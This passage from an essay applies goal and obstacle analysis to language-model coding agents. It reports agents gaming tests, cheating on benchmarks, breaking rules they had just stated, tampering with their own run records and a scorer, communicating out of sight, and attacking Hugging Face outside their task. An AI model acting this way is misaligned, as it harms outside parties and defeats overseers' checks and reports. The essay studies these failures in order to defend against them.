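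The engineer can also complete the set by adding a catch-all obstacle in which the tests pass but the defect remains for some reason not on the list. She can't prevent this obstacle, but the colleague's recalculation of ten invoices would detect many cases of it, whatever the reason, so one independent test of G is more useful than five more bans in the prompt.

### An assumption the agent can change

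In KAOS, an assumption such as A1 is supposed to depend on the environment, but the method does not stop the party responsible for a requirement from controlling the things an assumption mentions. This rarely matters in the classical examples, because the safety software in the nuclear plant cannot press the operator's buttons and a braking controller does not look for wet runways.

A language-model agent with a shell can change much of what A1 depends on. It tries one change after another until the tests pass, and some changes that make them pass also make A1 false. The harder the defect is to fix, the more often the agent will find one of these changes before it finds a repair.

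Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent games the tests 40% of the time when it cannot repair a defect. Of 100 easy defects, it repairs 95 and games the tests on two of the other five, so two of its 97 clean runs are false (2%). Of 100 hard defects, it repairs 40 and games the tests on 24 of the other 60, so 24 of its 64 clean runs are false (38%). A1 is far less reliable for hard defects, even though the agent's tendency to game the tests is the same. The earlier estimate that A1 holds in 95% of runs on comparable defects would therefore be too optimistic if tonight's defect is harder than the old ones.

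### Listing what the agent can write to

This difference suggests a check that an analyst can run before the agent starts. It is an inference from the argument above, not an established technique, and nobody seems to have tested it. For each assumption and each success test, the analyst lists everything its truth depends on and marks whatever the agent can change, directly or through something else it can change. She then removes the agent's access to each marked item or adds a test that doesn't rely on it. For A1, the result looks like this:

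| What A1 depends on | Can the agent change it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Expected totals in the test files | Yes | The final run uses a copy of the tests that the agent cannot reach |
| Settings of the test runner | Yes, they are in the repository | They come from the same copy |
| Sample invoices in the database | No, its account is read-only | None needed |
| The contracts | No | None needed |
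| The billing code | Yes, and it has to | The colleague picks the ten invoices only after the agent has stopped |

The engineer keeps a copy of his checked tests outside the container, and a script uses that copy for the final run. This closes the gap left by the colleague's morning check of the expected totals. The agent can still add tests, which the script runs separately. Sometimes a good repair will require changing an old test. The final run will then fail, and the colleague will have to spend time looking at it.

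The last row of the table shows the limit of the check. The agent's job is to change the billing code, so no choice of permissions can make A1 independent of the agent.

### How often agents game

METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. On METR's standard agent program, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

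| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the terms used here, scoring the cheats as successes measures whether the model meets R1, and scoring them as failures comes closer to measuring G. The two results differ by a factor of more than 20. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

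The cheating seems to be common on hard tasks. In a separate report, METR (2026) found cheating in 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest long tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that frontier coding agents tend to look for an existing answer to a hard problem instead of working it out. When the obvious traces of a published fix were missing, the agents looked deeper in the repository's history.

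*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, with tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, writing, protein design, board games and coding. Most tasks make it clear that the agent should do the work itself, then leave a clue that leads to a forbidden aid, such as another candidate's answer. Trying to use the forbidden material counts as cheating, but noticing the clue doesn't. The average cheating rate across the categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

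An agent's cheating rate in one category is weak evidence of its rate in the others. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing fix in the coding tasks, but it cheated in 90% of the mathematics episodes. The coding score covers only that one shortcut, so an agent that scores zero might still tamper with the billing tests. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned.

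*SpecBench* (2026) measures something closer to A1. Agents develop software from a specification and a set of visible tests, and the benchmark compares their pass rate on those tests with their pass rate on a hidden set. The gap grows with task complexity. The failures ranged from storing the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table to building features that worked separately but not together. That second kind of failure may involve no gaming at all.

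### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. As proof, it submits a "flag", a string of data that it should be able to reach only by breaking in. The requirement is that the agent submits the right flag, and the assumption is that an agent with the right flag has used the flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not let anyone break in.

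Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but the agents exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, which made the assumption false.

The agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they did not simply submit these flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the flags would have been accepted. Hundreds of agents then worked on deceiving the check they expected. They tried to alter the target software, the records of their own runs and the scoring itself. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of this work. To METR, the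 agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their task.

This complicates the advice to add a stronger check. An agent that expects a second check may try to game that one too, so the check needs the same analysis as A1. For example, the engineer can ask what the colleague's recalculation depends on and whether the agent can access any of it.

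The investigators spent six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. The incident involved a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, so it doesn't show how the typical agent behaves.

### Would an analyst have written the assumption down?

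The violated assumptions are obvious in hindsight, and the analysis of the London Ambulance Service had the same weakness. A stricter question is whether an analyst who knew only what people knew beforehand would have found the assumption by asking WHY about the success test. The answers in the table are judgements, and probably generous ones.

| Case | Violated assumption | Written down beforehand? | Would the list of writable things have flagged it? |
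|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks | A run that passes the hidden tests solved the task within the rules | Yes | In part, if the analyst noticed that the model's own code can affect the grading |
| Agents that look up a published fix | The patch is the agent's own work | Yes, if the principal wants to measure ability | No, because the agent only reads |
| ExploitGym flags | An agent with the right flag has used the flaw | Yes | No, because the agents worked the flags out |
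| ExploitGym records | The record shows what the agent did | Probably | Yes |
| ExploitGym isolation | The agents cannot communicate | Yes, OpenAI intended it | Only if somebody knew what the shared service let them write |

An analyst would probably have written down most of these assumptions in general terms, but she would have missed the particular way each one failed. No analyst would have derived an attack on another company from a list of assumptions about flags. As in Anthropic's incidents, an Avoid goal naming the systems in scope would have covered the attack, but only software could have enforced it, because the agents already knew they were out of scope.

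A list of what the agent can write to helps the analyst find opportunities for tampering, but it doesn't cover answers that the agent reads or works out. The analyst can add a column for what the agent can learn, but this matters only for some goals. If the billing agent finds a correct repair in the repository's history, the invoices are right and the engineer has no complaint, though a company testing whether the agent can do the work itself would consider this cheating. The engineer does care whether the agent can read the expected totals, because that makes special-casing possible.

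The assumption that the task can be done at all also belongs on the list. OpenAI's agents started to cheat mostly when their tasks were impossible, and the engineer can't be sure that tonight's defect can be fixed by five. R1′ on the billing page covers this case by letting the agent report that it is blocked.

### A missing requirement or a faulty motive

People who study specification gaming disagree about what is at fault. One view is that the specification lacks a requirement, and the principal got what she asked for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a program can pass every supplied test and still contain a bug without any deception, because optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough.

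One proposal is to express the principal's intention as a large collection of specific requirements, train the system on some of them, and test it on others it has not seen. The measure of alignment is the probability that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. For the billing agent, ten new invoices are only new examples of a requirement it was trained on. A new requirement might be that reprinting an old invoice gives the original total.

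This is a clear way to state the problem, but applying it takes many requirements. With Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method, a developer needs about 3,500 fresh requirements to estimate how much worse a system does on the whole collection than on the requirements it trained on, if the estimate is to be accurate to within 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 95% confidence. Someone also has to choose requirements that reflect the intention, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to do that.

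On the other view, the agent pursues the wrong goal, and rewording the objective doesn't change that. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned system as an adversary. They recommend training to prevent misalignment, backed by access controls and monitoring like those a company would use against an untrustworthy insider.

Experiments that change the wording of the instructions but keep the same agent support the first view. In a chess task, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence, replacing an instruction to beat the best chess programs with one about showing chess ability against other players, and cheating fell sharply. Adding "Don't cheat!" or asking for the agent's own work also reduced cheating, in some cases substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work.

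Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested two such changes in eight settings. In one setting, an agent must summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and a script checks only that every answer has the right format. Telling the agent to skip a task it could not solve cut the rate of invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate was still 7%. This supports R1′. The same kind of permission worked less well in programming tasks where one of the tests required a wrong result. Forbidding the specific exploit by name lowered the average rate of gaming for every model but one, which had started low. It brought the rate close to zero in a sales task but did not eliminate gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues add that such bans would probably help less in real use, where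 nobody knows all the possible exploits.

Other experiments keep the prompt the same and change the agent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers. On the same prompts, the rate of gaming rose by between 32% and 170%, so the specification can't explain the increase. Part of it may reflect greater skill, since some of the models could not get far enough in a task to game it before reinforcement learning.

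The clearest case for the second view is a run by Claude Opus 5 in CheatBench. After the checking tool had rejected its protein designs seven times, the agent wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, since using it would misrepresent its own abilities. It opened the file in its next step. Adding this requirement to the prompt would have told the agent nothing new, because it had just stated the requirement itself. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what leads to its actions.

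Rerunning a task with the exploit forbidden only roughly separates the two explanations. Gaming that continues isn't always due to a faulty motive, because models also break instructions they have no apparent reason to break. In the evidence so far, forbidding the exploit stops a substantial share of the gaming, but a substantial share also continues.

Even if every case of gaming came from a missing requirement, the completion argument shows that no analyst could supply every missing requirement. So the first view can be right about the cause and still offer no full remedy. A principal would need an agent that uses G to settle the cases her bans leave open, as a good colleague does, and a longer list of bans won't give her one. Her prompt already includes G, but that helps only if the agent pursues it. Permissions and the independent recalculation work whichever view is right, so she doesn't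 need to settle that question before tonight's release.

### Modelling the agent as an adversary

Van Lamsweerde and Letier compare obstacle refinement to fault trees, which show how a system can break, and threat trees, which show how somebody could attack it. Van Lamsweerde later extended the method with anti-goals, which are the goals of an attacker. The analyst refines an anti-goal by asking HOW, just as for an ordinary goal, until she reaches something the attacker can do.

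The engineer can apply this to the billing agent without believing that it is malicious. Her anti-goal is that the tests pass by five with no repair, and she asks how a party with the agent's tools could achieve it. She will again find the edited tests, the special-casing and the runner's settings. She may also notice that the agent could comment in the issue tracker to ask the test team to remove an "outdated" test. The list of writable things would probably have missed this, since a person would remove the test for the agent. She can respond by having the test team check with her before they remove a billing test today.

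An anti-goal model takes more work than a list of obstacles and leads to more restrictions, some of which will hinder an agent that is only trying to fix the defect. It also depends on guessing what the adversary wants. That is easy when the adversary is a thief, and fairly easy when it is an agent trying to make its tests pass. It would have been much harder with the agents in ExploitGym, which attacked a company to learn about a check they had only imagined.

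## Finding missed obstacles while the agent works

The engineer has done almost all of her analysis before the agent starts, but she can't list every obstacle to A1 in advance. The run produces new evidence, so she can treat the goal model as provisional, watch its assumptions while the agent works, and revise the model when one of them fails.

### Watching obstacles in a running system

Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues, in *Runtime Goal Models*, trace the monitoring of requirements in running systems back to Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather. Feather, Fickas, van Lamsweerde and colleagues linked this monitoring to obstacles in *Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (1998). Cailliau cites that paper for the idea that designers can leave the choice between responses until the system is running, because conditions may have changed by then.

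Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, built a program that does this. The analyst first writes a formula for every leaf obstacle and a list of possible responses with their costs. The program then repeats six steps:

1. It observes the system at regular intervals and records whether each leaf obstacle has occurred.
2. It works out how often each obstacle occurs.
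3. It combines these rates into a success rate for each high-level goal.
4. If a success rate is below the required level, it looks for the cheapest set of responses that restores it.
5. It adds those responses to the goal model.
6. It switches the running software over to them.

One example is a radar that measures the depth of a river. If dust spoils 5% of the readings and false echoes spoil 2% of the rest, the success rate is 1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 93.1%.

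Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the program on a simulation of the Brussels ambulance service with 15 ambulances and 158 leaf obstacles. Late at night, the simulated crews often forgot to press the buttons that report their status. The program switched to a component that detects the status automatically, and the success rate rose back above the required level. Some surprising results also helped them find mistakes in their own model, such as missing conditions and unrealistic time limits.

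The program chose only among responses prepared in advance, and could ask a person to step in if none was good enough. Discovering new obstacles in a running system was left to future work.

### How a missed obstacle becomes visible

A monitor of this kind returns "true" once no later event could make the formula false, "false" once no later event could make it true, and "inconclusive" until then. It can therefore never return "false" for an Achieve goal without a deadline, because the goal could still be met later. R1 has a deadline, but if the tests never pass, its monitor returns "inconclusive" until five o'clock. Earlier warnings have to come from checking for obstacles, such as a server that is down or the lack of a finished version at 4:20.

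Monitoring the listed obstacles doesn't reveal a missing one. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde calculate the success rate of a high-level goal from its leaf obstacles, so the calculated rate is too high when an obstacle is missing. To notice this, the analyst also has to measure how often the goal itself is met. Suppose somebody checks the river's depth by hand and finds that only 85% of the radar readings are right. The listed obstacles, dust and false echoes, can explain at most 7% of readings being wrong. Unless the monitors are faulty, at least another 8% are wrong for a reason that is not in the model.

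The billing task runs only once, so there are no rates to compare, but the same reasoning applies. The colleague checks G by recalculating the ten invoices. If a total is wrong and no listed obstacle has occurred, the list is missing an obstacle, and the engineer can start looking for it from the wrong invoice.

A company that runs the agent every day can also estimate how often obstacles occur, but old data can hide a recent change. Cailliau shows that ten new occurrences of an obstacle raise its measured rate from 50% to 75% if there were ten earlier observations, but only from 0.5% to 1.5% if there were a thousand. He suggests keeping only recent observations, such as the last hundred. With a language-model agent, the release of a new model version is an obvious time to restart the count.

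### The loop on the billing task

The engineer can go through what she relies on and ask what would tell her that it has failed.

| What the engineer relies on | Signal that it has failed | Who decides | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test server stays up until five | A health check fails | A program, which tells the agent to work without the tests for now | The estimate of how often the server fails |
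| A complete test run takes 40 minutes | Recent runs on the server took longer | A program, which brings forward the latest start of the final run | The domain property becomes an assumption with an up-to-date figure |
| Nobody else changes the billing tests today | Somebody else commits a change to them | The engineer | R1 states which tests count |
| The defect is in the repository | The agent reports a block and names a file elsewhere | The engineer and the owner of that file | A new obstacle and a response to it |
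| A1: the tests pass only if the totals are right | None until the colleague recalculates invoices | The colleague | A new obstacle to A1 and a new test |

Suppose the agent reports at noon that the wrong rounding comes from the shared library, which it cannot change. The engineer had assumed, without writing it down, that the defect was in the repository. She calls the library's owner, who agrees to correct it by three, leaving the agent time for a full test run before five. She then adds the assumption to the model, along with the obstacle that the defect is in a shared library, and assigns the library's correction to its owner. R2 stays the same, because the agent still changes nothing outside the repository.

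The new response needs its own obstacle analysis because other teams also use the library, and a correction that helps the billing service may change their totals. This would obstruct R2's parent goal of keeping the other teams' systems working.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recommend keeping such exceptions separate from the original goals. Otherwise, a goal G with two obstacles, O1 and O2, and two responses, C1 and C2, turns into

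(¬O1 ∧ ¬O2 ⇒ G) ∧ (O1 ⇒ C1) ∧ (O2 ⇒ C2)

and every subgoal inherits the extra conditions. Separate exceptions also suit a language-model agent, which follows each instruction less reliably as the prompt gets longer. The engineer can record the library obstacle in the model without adding a line about it to the prompt.

The log needs more detail than the goal model. Dalpiaz and colleagues point out that a goal model states each goal once, whereas a running system may pursue the same goal many times. Their meeting scheduler emails every participant, and the original model doesn't rule out processing a reply before sending the email. They therefore give every instance of a goal its own record, which shows whether the instance is running, waiting, finished or failed. For the billing task, the log has to show which version of the patch each test run and approval applies to.

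A program can safely make some of these decisions, such as switching to a response the engineer has already approved or making a limit stricter. For example, if test runs now take 65 minutes, the program can require the final run to start by 3:55. The engineer should make any decision that weakens a goal or widens the agent's permissions. This division is a suggestion, and nobody seems to have tested it on language-model agents.

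### Reading a failure as an obstacle

The engineer could also look for failures before she relies on the agent. Bennaceur and colleagues do this in REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail), the framework behind their braking study. They write a grammar of possible traffic scenes. An evolutionary algorithm then generates scenes from the grammar, favouring those in which the car violates a requirement. They discard failures in scenes that the system was never meant to handle.

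They then treat each remaining failure as a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R and look for the condition that caused it, which they add to a KAOS model as an obstacle. The failures fell into three groups: children who look small to the camera, pedestrians who don't stand out from the background, and fog. The repair changes S, R or D, depending on which is at fault. For example, they might change S by retraining the detector or making the car brake more cautiously.

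Only a change to S is certain to change how the car drives. If the engineers declare fog out of scope, the entailment D, S ⊨ R may hold again, but the car still won't see children in fog. This is one reason Bennaceur and colleagues leave changes to R and D to people, who have to judge whether a failure is acceptable.

In their simulator, the original system hit the child in every run of the failing scenes. Several repairs changed S, with mixed results:

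- Retraining on 1,000 images of child pedestrians removed the collisions in normal weather.
- Retraining on 50 examples made almost no difference.
- A larger detector was more accurate but slower, so the car still braked too late at short distances.
- Braking gently as soon as the detector was 30% confident, and fully above 85%, reduced collisions with children to two in 25 runs without any retraining.

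Bennaceur and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from 100% to 8% through repairs at several levels, but the 8% comes from cautious braking alone. They acknowledge that the experiments don't separate the effect of REAL from that of the repair techniques. They don't claim that the search finds every failure or that the cycle of repairs ends. In one cycle, a detector that missed fewer children also caused more unnecessary braking.

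The evidence comes from one learned component in a driving simulator, not a language-model agent. A grammar of traffic scenes is feasible because a few features describe a scene well enough, but nobody has a comparable grammar for everything an agent with a shell may encounter. The changed environments that Singh and colleagues built for command-line agents are a step toward one, and the same three repairs would apply to the failures these environments exposed.

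### A language model as the analyst

Much of obstacle analysis is tedious, which is a reason to have a language model do it. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that uses language models for STPA, the hazard analysis that Doshi and colleagues applied to a calendar agent. STPA looks for unsafe control actions, meaning actions that lead to harm in some situation. The tool listed 45 to 183 of them per system, depending on the system and the model.

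To avoid relying on the model to be thorough, the tool uses an ordinary program to pair every action of every controlling part with each of the four ways an action can be unsafe. The model has to fill in each combination or explain why it doesn't apply. An engineer could do the same for a goal model by pairing every leaf goal with every entry in van Lamsweerde and Letier's checklist. Twelve leaf goals and seven entries give 84 questions, which few people would work through for a bug fix.

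Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool by having it analyse itself. They had already used STPA to derive 29 safety principles for such tools, 21 about the analysis a tool writes and eight about the software around it, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. They then counted how many of these the tool's analysis of itself contained. The count depended heavily on the models used. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, the analysis contained 18 of the 21 principles about the analysis and all eight about the software, but with a weaker pair of models it contained 12 and three.

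The scores are less reliable than they look, because a program counted a principle as present if the text contained certain words. The tool's instructions already included the principles, so copying them could raise the score. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment the models raised the most hazards of this kind when the instructions contained no principles. But an earlier jump in the count to full marks disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment under controlled conditions.

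None of their four main findings compares the tool with human analysts, so they don't show whether an engineer would miss less with the tool. Human analysts aren't a perfect standard either. In the police project described earlier, two researchers working from the same interviews matched on fewer than half of their goals.

A more basic problem is that the analyst may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the billing agent misreads the rounding rule, the same model is likely to misread it when listing what could go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent runs into a certain obstacle in 10% of tasks and the analyst overlooks that obstacle in 20% of them. If the two errors are independent, the obstacle occurs without warning in 2% of tasks. If they have the same cause, the figure can be as high as 10%. Adding a second model helps only if its errors differ from the first one's.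 Tetteh and colleagues count a principle as present if either model raises it, so the pair misses only what both models miss. However, Anthropic made both models in their stronger pair, so the two may share errors.

A model can also do the analysis during the task, when the agent has read files the engineer has never opened. Before a risky step, a program could ask the agent which facts it is relying on and log the answers, so the engineer can find the assumption about the shared library before it fails. But the agent may not know its own assumptions, or may have a reason to omit one. A separate model could read the log instead, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was poor at locating violations in HINTBench, even after the run had ended.

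A model's list is therefore a good source of questions, but a short list isn't evidence that little can go wrong. The engineer also needs time to read the list, about three hours for 183 unsafe control actions at a minute each.

### When the signal is missing, late or ignored

Some assumptions give no signal while the agent works. The most important is A1, which gives none because no program in the billing task can observe DefectFixed. The engineer can get a partial signal from a script that recalculates the sample invoices after each patch and lists every changed total that no failing test covers. This could reveal a patch that breaks credit notes in Swiss francs, if the samples include such a note. It wouldn't reveal totals that were wrong before and stayed wrong.

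Other signals arrive too late, because a monitor helps only if the problem can be detected and dealt with before the harm occurs. In the ambulance simulation, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's program compared the success rates every five minutes and needed about two more minutes to select a response. This may be fast enough for a traffic jam, but an agent can delete a branch or post a customer's debts in a second. In the authorization benchmark, most of the agents that both overstepped and contacted their principal made contact only after their first forbidden action. For actions that nobody can undo, the engineer needs to block the action or require confirmation beforehand. She can sometimes also make an action reversible by delaying its effect, as the billing team does when it holds the invoices.

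The engineer may also stop reading the alarms if most of them are false. Suppose monitors check ten of an agent's assumptions every ten minutes for seven hours, and one check in a hundred gives a false alarm. That makes 420 checks and about four false alarms per agent. If she supervises ten agents and two assumptions really fail that day, she gets about 44 alarms, of which two are real.

Requiring two failed checks in a row would remove many false alarms, but each real alarm would arrive ten minutes later. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde face the same trade-off, because their program has to collect enough observations before it changes anything. The engineer can also reserve alarms for decisions that only she can make and let programs handle the rest. The risk gate of Almohammadi and colleagues similarly counts repeated prompting as a growing risk. Stop conditions like those in the Agentic Delegation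 Policy still work when nobody reads the alarm, if a program enforces them.

### Revisions that drift from the goal

In the rush-hour simulation, the program selected two responses to traffic jams. One sent another ambulance when the first was stuck. The other relaxed a goal, without changing any software, to give crews more time to get from the incident to the hospital. Some of the improvement in the success rate may therefore have come from the easier goal.

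Cailliau and van Lamsweerde set conditions for adding a response to a goal model. A goal that the obstacle doesn't obstruct must stay at least as strong as before, and the refinements must still be sound. These conditions confine weakening to the goals that the obstacle affects, but they don't limit how far repeated revisions can weaken those goals. Over several weeks, the engineer's goal could change like this:

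1. The code computes the right total for every invoice.
2. The code computes the right total for every invoice except credit notes in Swiss francs.
3. The code computes the right total for the invoices that the tests cover.
4. The tests pass.

If the tests' expected totals are correct and no test covers a Swiss franc credit note, each version of the goal is weaker than the one before. Each revision may have had a good reason, and each makes the goal more likely to be met. But the probability that every invoice is right hasn't changed, and the goal is now the one-sentence request that the engineer started with.

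Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recommend keeping the original goal in the model mainly for readability, but doing so also lets the engineer compare each revision with the first version, not just the previous one. She can record each weakening of the goal as an exception, with its date, reason, approver and expiry date. The colleague should still draw his sample of ten from all the invoices, including any that an exception covers. Permissions can also drift, so any extra access she grants the agent for tonight should end with the release.

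Some changes to a goal are corrections rather than drift. For example, the accounts department may tell the engineer that it also needs last month's wrong invoices replaced, which G did not cover. She can distinguish a correction from drift by asking WHY about the revised goal. The goal above G is that customers pay what they owe. Replacing last month's invoices is a correction because it serves that goal. Leaving out credit notes in Swiss francs is drift, even if it is the only way to release tonight.
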